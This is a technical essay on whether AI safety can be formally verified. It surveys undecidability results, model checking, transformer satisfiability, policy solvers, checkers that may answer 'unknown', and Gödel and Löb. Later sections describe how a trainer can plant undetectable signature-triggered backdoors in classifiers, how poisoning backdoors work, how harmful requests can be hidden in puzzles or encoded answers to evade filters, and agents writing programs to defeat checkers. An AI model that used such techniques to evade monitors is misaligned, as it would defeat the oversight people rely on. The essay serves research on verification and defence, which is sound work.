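Agarwal's second argument is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it can't tell an aligned system from a misaligned one if they differ only on inputs it hasn't tried. For example, suppose a system outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only when the input is above 0.04 and at most 0.06, so a verifier that tries no inputs in that range can't tell them apart.

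But Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system itself, so the verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and very fast. The second argument is therefore about testing and does not apply to a verifier that can examine how the system works.

An experiment in the paper has the same weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and used interval bounds to check whether its output stayed above a required level. The check succeeded when it covered 49 per cent of the input region but was inconclusive at 64 per cent. Agarwal presents the failure on the full region as the gap that the theorem predicts. But a better verifier could check the full region piece by piece. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

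Gumbau Mezquita claims more broadly that any system general enough to count as artificial general intelligence is too expressive for an algorithm to certify. For a fixed system, he relies on Rice's theorem, treating the requirement as a property of the function the system computes. He concedes that exhaustive search can decide whether any one finite system meets the requirement. In his theorem about finite systems, he states that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations at once, so this result is also about a whole class.

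Whether a system that can carry out any computation can be certified depends on the requirement one wants to prove. For example, a program might run any program a user supplies and print "yes" if the result is 1 and "no" if it is anything else. It can carry out any computation, but it's easy to prove that it never prints anything except "yes" or "no".

He next considers systems that modify themselves. Under certain conditions on how they change, he proves that no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate. The theorem looks correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose the requirement is that a program always answers, and each version creates its successor by this rule:

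- work out the current version's answers to inputs 0 and 1;
- if both exist and are equal, the successor gives that answer plus one on every input;
- otherwise, the successor never answers.

The rule meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. For example, a program that returns its own input always answers, but its successor never does. If the first version instead always answers 0, the next always answers 1, the one after that always answers 2, and so on. This system never stops changing, yet a short induction proves that every version always answers. Gumbau Mezquita might reply that the system is not general in his sense, but then the conclusion depends on how he defines generality, and the theorem adds little to it.

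His third argument is that an adequate AI supervisor of a general AI system must be equally general, and so must need a supervisor of its own. This may be true of a supervisor that has to judge behaviour unaided, but it isn't true of a proof checker. Lean's kernel could not find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but it could check one. The kernel also doesn't need to modify itself, unlike the supervisors in his theorem.

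### Complexity and "measure zero"

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) makes a claim about single actions, which should be the easiest thing to certify. Each case is a string x that records an input, an output and a policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least a fixed share of all strings of that length comply with their policies. Some of these compliant strings must be highly complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

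He then proves that a sound formal theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies, and K(x) is greater than n" once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print x. The program needs little information beyond n, which takes only about log n digits to write. So x would have a description shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

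The theorem is sound and is close to a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Hasan then concludes that the theory can't certify that all such cases comply, but this doesn't follow. The theory can't prove that x is complex, but nobody needs to know that to check compliance. For example, if a policy forbids payments over $500, a gate can compare the amount with 500 however complicated the rest of the record is.

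Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is good advice but is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He defines certification as the existence of a proof in the theory, so if a compliant output had no proof, there would be no proof to attach.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that achieving safety through machine learning is logically impossible. People use machine learning because they can't list every rule for complex behaviour. Yao argues that teaching a system to be safe would take examples that cover the rules in every context, and that people could produce those examples only if they already had the full list of rules.

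A rule can cover cases nobody has listed, as an invariant does. A developer also doesn't have to teach the model every rule, because an external gate can enforce some of them.

Yao adds five mathematical claims. Three concern training and storage: examples of rare disasters are unobtainable, safety rules hold more information than a network can store, and training for capability works against safety. The other two, which bear more directly on verification, are that safe policies have "measure zero" among all policies and that checking whether a policy is safe is coNP-complete. Yao assumes that capable systems can fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and that a system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. Yao also assumes that a larger alignment error never lowers the risk, and that society tolerates less error as capability grows.

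"Measure zero" means that a policy picked at random has zero probability of being safe. Developers don't pick policies at random, so this doesn't rule out building a safe one, just as a person can draw a line in a plane even though its points have measure zero there.

When the answer to a coNP-complete question is "no", a short certificate can prove it, which here is an input that leads to harm. No known algorithm answers such a question quickly in every case, but the question is still decidable, and the verifiers in the previous section answer thousands of similar ones. Yao concludes that we can limit AI systems to what people can verify, accept some risk, or find new methods. The first option is close to the best reply to all four papers.

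### Building only what can be verified

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, has argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary programs, because people can choose to build only systems designed to be verified. Kang and Kim agree that engineers should design a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

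Engineers already do this on a small scale. The Linux kernel lets people add small programs through a mechanism called eBPF, which runs only those that its verifier can prove safe. The verifier rejects some safe programs, and their developers have to rewrite them. Pérez-Acle states the general principle that a checker that always reaches a verdict can do its job whenever there is a decidable set that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The checker may allow or refuse the remaining safe programs. The theorems in this section rule out such a checker only if it must allow every safe program.

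The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to build a highly capable AI system this way. Training produces a network without a proof, and an agent that writes and runs new code can produce exactly the programs that are hard to check. An agent trying to get past a checker could write them on purpose, so their rarity among random programs would offer little assurance. This objection is serious, but it concerns what engineers know how to do, and a theorem about all programs can't settle that.

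Omohundro's approach doesn't require a proof for every part of the system, since a verified gate can control an unverified model. With such a gate, the thesis program is harmless whether or not M halts, because the gate blocks the program's second line. But someone still has to list the actions to block, and Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in his proofs is not a model of harm.

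## Restrictions that make safety decidable, and the cost of deciding

The proofs in the previous section are about programs that can run forever and use any amount of memory. Real computers have limited memory, and engineers can also limit how long a program runs or what its language can express. Under many such limits, an algorithm can decide safety in every case, but it may need more time or memory than is available.

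The table below gives the cost of deciding in the worst case, relative to the size of the system's description. NP-complete has the same meaning as for ReLU networks. Three larger classes also appear:

- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes;
- NEXP contains those for which every yes has a certificate, which may be exponentially long;
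- EXPSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with an exponential amount of memory.

The *complete* questions of a class are the hardest ones in it. Theorists have proved that the complete questions of NEXP and EXPSPACE have no fast algorithm, and most experts believe the same is true for NP and PSPACE.

| System | Question | Decidable? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with unlimited time and memory | Does it ever break the rule? | No | |
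| Program with a fixed amount of memory | Does it ever break the rule? | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Any program | Does it break the rule within T steps? | Yes | About T steps |
| Finite-state system with clocks | Can it reach a forbidden state? | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| The same system with a clock that can pause | Can it reach a forbidden state? | No | |
| Recurrent ReLU network, exact arithmetic | Can it reach a forbidden output within T steps? | Yes | NP-complete or NEXP-complete |
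| Recurrent ReLU network, exact arithmetic | Can it ever reach a forbidden output? | No | |
| Transformer, at most n tokens of input | Does any text produce a forbidden output? | Yes | NP-complete or NEXP-complete |
| Transformer, fixed precision, input of any length | Does any text produce a forbidden output? | Yes | NEXP-hard or worse |
| Transformer, precision that grows with the input | Does any text produce a forbidden output? | No | |
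| Transformer with unlimited working text | Does it ever write a forbidden output? | No | |
| Access policies in Cedar | Do they permit any request beyond a given limit? | Yes | At least NP-hard |

Where the table gives two complexities, the lower one applies when the limit is written in tally marks and the higher one when it is written in binary. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, and a limit of one million takes a million tally marks but only 20 binary digits.

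### Model checking

A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many *states*, where a state is the program's memory contents and current position. *Model checking* explores every state the program can reach.

The proof about the directory cleaner assumed that no other program interferes. Model checking can find out what happens if one does. Suppose the directory contains a single folder called `old`. The cleaner checks whether `old` is a link and, if it isn't, deletes its contents. Another program may at any moment replace `old` with a link to the user's documents. The two programs together have seven reachable states:

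| State | Cleaner | `old` | Next state if the cleaner acts | Next state if the other program acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About to check | Folder | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | About to delete | Folder | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | About to check | Link | 6 | |
| 4 | Finished | Folder | | 6 |
| 5 | About to delete | Link | 7 | |
| 6 | Finished | Link | | |
| 7 | Has deleted the documents | Link | | |

The model checker starts with state 1, adds every state that one move can reach, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It reaches state 7 by the path 1, 2, 5, 7, in which the cleaner checks the folder, the other program swaps it for a link, and the cleaner deletes the documents. This path is a certificate that the system is unsafe. A test would probably miss it, because the swap has to happen in the instant between the check and the deletion.

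Suppose the cleaner locks the folder when checking it, so the other program can't replace it until the cleaner has finished. This removes the move from state 2 to state 5, and the model checker reaches only states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. "The system is in one of these five states" is an invariant, since it holds at the start and every move preserves it. It also excludes the deletion, so the list of five states is a certificate of safety that a small program can check.

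Model checking can also decide liveness in a finite system. A run that never finishes must eventually repeat a state, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the work never gets done. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 machines of a simple kind with three states. Of these, 1,850 never perform the forbidden act, 1,452 never leak their secret and 392 answer every request. No algorithm can make any of these three classifications for programs in general.

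### State explosion

Every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. With 300 bits, which is less than 38 bytes, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A checker that examined a billion states a second would need about 2 × 10⁸¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The numbers of states also multiply when programs run together, so ten programs with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*.

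Most of those states may be unreachable, and a model checker can examine the others in groups. It can represent a large set of states by a formula, such as "the list is empty", and work out in one step where the whole set leads. It can also ignore the order of two actions that don't affect each other. These methods make many real systems practical to check, but no known method works quickly on all of them.

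### Time limits

Another way to make safety decidable is to stop every program after T steps. A checker can then run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right can't do much better than this on every program. For any given checker, he writes a program that can refer to its own code:

```
ask the checker whether this program is safe for T steps
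if the answer is yes, delete thesis.doc
if the answer is no, do nothing
```

If the checker answers early enough to leave time for the deletion before the limit, its answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore take too long on this program to leave that time. On ordinary models of a computer, it needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps. The program is short, because it only has to contain the checker and the digits of T.

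Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. With a limit of 1,024, a checker that simulates the program for half the limit approved it after 513 steps, and the program broke the rule at step 515. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. So a checker that must be right about every program can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running each program in a sandbox for the full time and blocking the forbidden act if it occurs.

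He also applies the theorem to machines with m bits of memory. Such a machine has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't broken the rule after 2ᵐ steps, it never will. Whether these machines have a fast checker is an open problem, because the question is PSPACE-complete. He writes that checking them can take on the order of 2ᵐ steps, but his argument doesn't establish this. The program that defeats a checker has to run that checker, which may need more than m bits, so the program may not fit on the machine. His result about memory does hold. A checker that is always right about m-bit programs needs at least m bits itself, up to a constant that depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise, one of those programs could contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts.

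In his random sample from the previous section, half of the unsafe programs broke the rule within about six steps, and the slowest took 123.

Running a confidentiality test for longer doesn't remove every error. Suppose a program publishes the same endless series of values whatever its secret is, but publishes one every two steps for one secret and one every three steps for another. After 12 steps it has published six values in one run and four in the other, so a test that compares the two runs wrongly reports a leak, as it would at any later cut-off. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs failed for this reason, however long the test ran.

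A time limit also has to apply to everything the program does. If an agent can save its work to a file and start again, a one-hour limit on each run doesn't limit the agent's total running time.

### Clocks and physical quantities

Many safety rules involve time, such as "cancel the payment if no confirmation arrives within five seconds". A *timed automaton* is a finite-state system with clocks. A clock can have infinitely many values, but the rules compare it only with a few whole numbers. A checker can therefore group the values into finitely many cases, according to the whole seconds on each clock and which clock will reach its next whole second first.

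*Hybrid automata* also include quantities that change at other rates. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second or falls by 2 to 4, depending on a valve. The paper proves that safety stays decidable, with the same computational complexity as for timed automata, under two conditions. The rules must not compare two quantities that change at different rates, and the system must reset a quantity whenever its rate changes. A real tank breaks the second condition, because turning the valve doesn't reset the water level.

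Dropping either condition makes the question undecidable. Adding one stopwatch (a clock that can pause) to a timed automaton is enough to make it undecidable. A clock's exact value has unlimited digits, so the system can use it to store a number of any size and simulate any program.

Checking safety only up to a time limit doesn't always make it decidable. According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), a time limit makes safety decidable for a broad class of hybrid automata if no quantity ever decreases, but not if quantities can both rise and fall. The mathematical model allows any number of steps within one second, while a real controller can take only a limited number. Limiting the number of steps in the model makes safety decidable again.

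### Networks that run in a loop

Sälzer and Lange's NP-completeness result applies to a ReLU network that runs once. A recurrent network uses its output as its next input and can run indefinitely. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that such a network can simulate any program even with at most four units per layer.

The network stores a string of bits as one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. If the first digit is 1, the number is at most ½, and if it is 3, the number is at least ¾. A ReLU network's output can't jump suddenly, but it can change gradually between ½ and ¾, where no encoded number falls, so the network can read the first digit exactly. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 then removes that digit, leaving 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4.

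Earlier constructions worked only if the input was a number of this special form, but verifiers check every point in a region. Bournez and colleagues added a fourth number that becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and stays positive afterward. Inputs of the wrong form therefore can't produce spurious violations.

Whole numbers can serve as unlimited memory too. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that safety is undecidable for a device repeatedly controlled by a network, even if all the network's weights are whole numbers, the device does almost nothing and there is only one starting position.

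All these proofs need numbers with unlimited digits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network storing D numbers of k bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ states. Safety is decidable when the number of states is finite, but ten 32-bit numbers allow more states than the 300 bits discussed above. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, found the same pattern for state space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that some language models use. The question is undecidable in general but decidable if the developer fixes either the input length or the number of bits.

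### Transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text, which is a safety question if accepting stands for a forbidden output. The paper proves that no algorithm can solve this problem for every such transformer if texts can have any length and the precision of the arithmetic grows with the text.

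Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, give a simpler reason. A transformer with two attention layers can count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy an equation. For the equation

x² = 2y² + 1,

it could accept a text with three a's and two b's, because 9 = 8 + 1. Asking whether it accepts any text is then the same as asking whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can answer that for every equation of this general kind.

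Deployed models use a fixed number of bits for each number, which makes it decidable whether a model accepts at least one text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved, for one common way of encoding word positions, that if such a transformer accepts some text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. Any longer text contains a passage that one can cut without changing the result. An algorithm can therefore decide the question by trying every text up to that length.

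In other designs, the shortest accepted text can be even longer. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied simplified transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other and may be restricted to earlier ones. They built transformers that accept only a complete record of a very long calculation, such as counting up to a number with 2ⁿ binary digits. Attention lets the transformer compare each part of the record with the same part one step earlier. The transformer's size grows only moderately with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens, which is more than 10¹⁵⁴ for n = 9. Deciding whether a transformer of this simplified kind accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete.

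The researchers constructed these worst cases, and a trained model may be easier to analyse. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters. A deployed model has a limited context, so one could in principle try every text it can read. But GPT-2, which reads up to 1,024 tokens, has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible texts of the full length, which is too many to try.

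Language models also write working text and read it back, often called *chain of thought*. Each new token can record one step of a calculation, and attention can look up earlier steps. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with unlimited chain of thought can simulate any program, so the halting argument applies to them. The constructions need either arithmetic that becomes more precise as the text grows or, in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a somewhat larger network for a longer calculation. A fixed model with a limited context can't perform unlimited computation by itself.

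An agent that saves files and runs programs has much more memory, up to the size of its disk. Its safety is still decidable in theory, because a disk with 8 trillion bits has only finitely many states. No computer could go through them all, so whether the agent's safety is decidable makes little practical difference.

### Languages designed for analysis

Some languages leave out features that would make analysis impossible. Cedar, the policy language in the section on gates, has no loops. *Cedar* (2024) describes a symbolic compiler, a program that turns any set of policies into formulas that an SMT solver can always decide. The language was designed to allow this. Deciding the formulas can still take a lot of computation in the worst case, since a policy can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not" much as a 3SAT problem does.

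Suppose a company has 200 policies and wants to be sure that they never let the cleaning agent delete a file outside the cache. It can write that limit as another policy, which permits everything except such deletions. The solver then searches for a request that the 200 policies permit and the limit forbids. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the search covers every possible request and every possible arrangement of users and folders. If the solver finds nothing, it has proved that the 200 policies never allow such a deletion. *AutoCedar* points out that many requirements can be written as policies in this way.

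The same comparison catches mistakes when someone rewrites a policy. In an example from the *Cedar* paper, a new version of the rules for a to-do list application was meant to stop interns from creating lists. The solver found that the new version also stopped them from viewing their own lists.

These proofs establish which requests the policies permit. They don't cover what the agent will request or what a permitted tool will do.

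### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

For ordinary programming languages, a checker can always finish and never approve an unsafe program, provided that it may sometimes answer "unknown". *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a general method for building such checkers. The checker runs the program on rough descriptions of its data instead of exact values. For the cleaning assistant, it might describe each path only as "inside", "outside" or "could be either". Consider this program:

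```
if n > 0 { p := "cache/old" } else { p := "thesis.doc" }
if n > 0 { delete(p) }
```

After the first line, the checker's description of p is "could be either". At the second line, it can't rule out that the program deletes an outside file, so it returns "unknown". The program is safe, because it deletes p only when p is in the cache. A checker that also tracked n could prove this, but would need more computation.

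For a loop, the checker repeats the calculation until its descriptions stop changing, and the result is a loop invariant. With only three possible descriptions of a path, this takes a few rounds. If the checker instead describes a counter by its range, the range may grow from 0–1 to 0–2 to 0–3 without end. To finish, the checker jumps to a looser description, such as "0 or more". The interval bounds for neural networks in an earlier section are another example of the method.

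*Type systems* work similarly but involve the programmer more. A language could have a type `InsidePath` whose values can be created by only one function, which first follows every link and checks the result. If `delete` accepts only this type, the compiler rejects any program that tries to delete an unchecked path. It also rejects a safe program in which such a deletion would run only if an impossible condition held, such as 1 = 2. The programmer can usually see why and rewrite the program.

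How often a checker answers "unknown" depends on the property. Pérez-Acle ran sound checks on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. The checks settled safety for 98.2 per cent of the programs, but they settled confidentiality for only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct answer he knew. The checks gave no wrong answers for either property.

### Lists of programs to admit

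A gate that decides which programs may run can treat "unknown" as a refusal, as long as it doesn't refuse a program that it has to admit. By Pérez-Acle's theorem from the previous section, a gate that always reaches a verdict needs a decidable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

O contains the programs the gate must admit, and P contains all the permitted programs. If the gate may keep a program waiting indefinitely, a confirmable set is enough. With proof-carrying code, for example, a program can wait until someone finds a proof for it.

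For the cleaning assistant, O might contain every script that consists only of deletion commands, each with a written-out path inside a cache that contains no links. The gate can recognise these scripts by reading them and refuse everything else, so it never has to decide whether a complicated script would eventually delete the thesis.

A simple list of permitted programs can exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite machines. A list of machines with no forbidden operations admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that publish nothing admitted 35.3 per cent of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five. Model checking would have admitted every compliant machine, so these losses come from the crudeness of the lists, and better lists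 could reduce them.

Under the theorem, the gate's owner chooses O. If the owner wants the gate to admit every useful safe program an AI system might write, a suitable list may not exist, and nobody has defined "useful" precisely enough to find out.

### Systems that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2024) propose making safety part of an AI system's design. They would build the system from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and require it to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

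Knowing that a program always halts doesn't make its safety decidable. For any computation M, one can write a program that takes a number n, simulates M for n steps, and deletes the thesis if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on every input only if M never halts. Pérez-Acle notes that Melo and colleagues consider systems with inputs of a fixed length, which avoids the problem. Such a system has finitely many inputs and halts on each, so a checker can try them all if there are few enough.

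Building a system from verified parts can avoid that search, but only for requirements that still hold when the parts are combined. If none of the parts can delete an outside file, a system made only of those parts can't either. But parts that each obey Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file can break it together. If one part only reads files and another only sends messages, a system that combines them can read a file and then send a message.

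Developers can easily make a language model halt by limiting the length of its answers. It is harder to find operations that are simple enough to verify but can still be combined into a capable system.

### Questions that cryptography makes hard

A worst-case result such as NP-completeness does not establish how often hard cases occur. Cryptography provides ways to produce hard cases on purpose, so it can show what an attacker might do to a verifier.

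*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes a company that pays someone to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can add a *backdoor* that lets them change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly. One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. People who can only run the classifier can't find an input that triggers the backdoor unless they can forge signatures. People who can read its code might notice the part that checks for signatures.

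Another version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks that start from randomly chosen features, and the trainer inserts the backdoor by tampering with the random choices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one. No efficient and sound verifier can therefore prove the honestly trained network robust from its weights alone, because it would then have to accept the tampered network too. A buyer could block this backdoor by supplying the random numbers and checking that the trainer used them.

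*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker, who influences training only through the labels on some of the training examples, can't get the same protection. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction became more successful together when the trigger depended on a secret position in the text. Both stayed at chance for another trigger, which was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

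Kaneko's result doesn't cover the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random choices or the weights. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and someone who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor is unlikely to have them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves, again under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve. If the model has enough time to solve it but the filter doesn't, the filter can't identify the request. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's answers is infeasible. For example, a model could encode an answer that the user knows how to decode.

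They conclude that developers can't leave judgment to a filter outside the model. This is convincing for a filter that has to work out what a text means with fewer resources than the model. A filter as powerful as the model could also solve the puzzle, but it would have to do about as much work as the model. The result also doesn't apply to the gates on tool calls described earlier. An agent may receive its instructions in a puzzle, but a bank can transfer money only if the agent names the amount and the recipient, and the gate can check both.

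## Whether a system can certify itself

The checkers described so far are all separate from the AI system whose work they check. A capable enough system might also try to certify itself. It could try to certify its individual answers, its reasoning in general, or a successor it builds, and what it can establish differs in each case.

### Models that prove each answer

A model's average score doesn't tell a user whether one particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to prove each answer to a checker, which they call the *verifier*:

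1. The model receives an input and outputs an answer.
2. The verifier sends the model a question and the model replies. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The verifier accepts or rejects the answer.

Such an exchange is an *interactive proof*. The verifier may choose its questions at random, in which case it has a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that they differ. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

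A person has to write the verifier and prove that it is sound, meaning that on any input, no model, however powerful, can get it to accept a wrong answer with more than some small probability *s*. The guarantee about the model itself is weaker. Its *verifiability* is the probability, over inputs drawn at random from a given distribution, that it outputs an answer and gets the verifier to accept it. The model may therefore fail to prove some correct answers.

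Amit and colleagues tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. To prove this, the model also outputs the numbers 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159 and that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left side, so it can't be larger than 53. An answer of 1 would have passed the division test, but no two integers could have completed the proof, because the left side is always a multiple of 53. The proof has only one round and no randomness, so *s* is 0.

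They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find the two extra numbers. Training with these steps took about 75 minutes. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted, took more than a month.

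The model in the second row was nearly always right but could prove only about three-fifths of its answers. An ordinary program finds greatest common divisors and their proofs almost instantly, so the experiment only shows that models can learn to find and prove these answers. Each model learned one task, and every new task needs its own verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained, which could extend the idea to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a trained verifier is much harder to prove sound.

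Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every question in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. This includes the question of whether a program with a fixed amount of memory ever breaks a rule. Nobody knows of a short ordinary certificate for every program that never breaks the rule. However, the system that answers the verifier's questions may need an impractical amount of computation.

Tasks that depend on human judgment are harder, because the verifier can't reproduce the judgments. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long contract in which people would have to judge every passage. They cite a proof that no efficient method works for all such tasks, since the result may depend on every judgment being right. Their method works if the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the judgments change. The verifier then has to recheck only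 a sample, whose size is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

They suggest that asking several people each question could make many tasks robust in this way. This doesn't help much if one bad passage makes the whole contract unacceptable. Suppose ten people judge each of 500 passages, and the majority decides. Changing six of the 5,000 judgments can reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the contract. ε must then be below 0.12 per cent, and the verifier would have to recheck about 800 judgments, more than one per passage. The same problem arises when the requirement is that nothing in a text is harmful, since a single harmful passage violates it.

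### Proofs of which model ran

A company can also prove that a particular model produced an output. It first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties it to the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each output with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produces it from the user's input. As *zkComposer* (2026) points out, users could rerun the model if they had the weights, but companies usually keep those secret.

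A proof of this kind prevents a company from charging for one model and secretly running a cheaper one, but it doesn't show that the output is right. If the committed model wrongly answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 51, the company can still prove that the model gave that answer. The proof could also link an output to a network that someone has proved robust, provided that both proofs are about the same arithmetic. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a system that rounds a model's numbers before proving anything about it. Accuracy stayed about the same in tests, but a robustness proof for the original network might not hold for the rounded one.

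These proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and that the user could check the proof in 2.36 seconds. The paper's own method needs only milliseconds for both steps, but it reveals only the values along one path through the network, so it doesn't necessarily give the same guarantee. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so that many computers can share the work.

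*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the cost of such proofs for the largest models is still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and none of the four vendors it studied offers them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A system that proves each of its answers hasn't proved that its method of proof is reliable. Suppose it reasons in a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. T is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

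Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". Then:

if T proves □P → P, T also proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. So T can prove that it is reliable about P only if it already proves P.

To see why, suppose T proved □P → P for every statement P, including 0 = 1. By a standard technique, one can write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then 0 = 1". The argument then has four steps:

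1. If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. From these two facts T derives 0 = 1.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves 0 = 1".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Combining this with step 2 gives "if T proves L, then 0 = 1". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
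4. By step 1, T proves 0 = 1.

A theory T that proves "if T proves P, then P" (written □P → P) for every statement P also proves a falsehood, 0 = 1. The same reasoning with any other statement P in place of 0 = 1 gives Löb's theorem, which is that T proves P if it proves □P → P. Gödel's theorem follows too, because "T is consistent" is □P → P with 0 = 1 as P.

A checker generally can't prove its own soundness, so it can't certify a program that deletes a thesis only if the checker certifies that program as safe.

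Despite these theorems, T can prove that a particular program applies T's rules correctly, since this doesn't require T's axioms to be true. A theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't be good evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the claim that it is consistent.

### Where the chain of trust ends

A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent. The simplest is T with "T is consistent" as an extra axiom. But this theory can't prove its own consistency, so proving that requires a still stronger one, and, as Kang and Kim note, the regress never ends. The stronger theory also doesn't help someone who doubts T, because if T is inconsistent, so is every theory that contains it.

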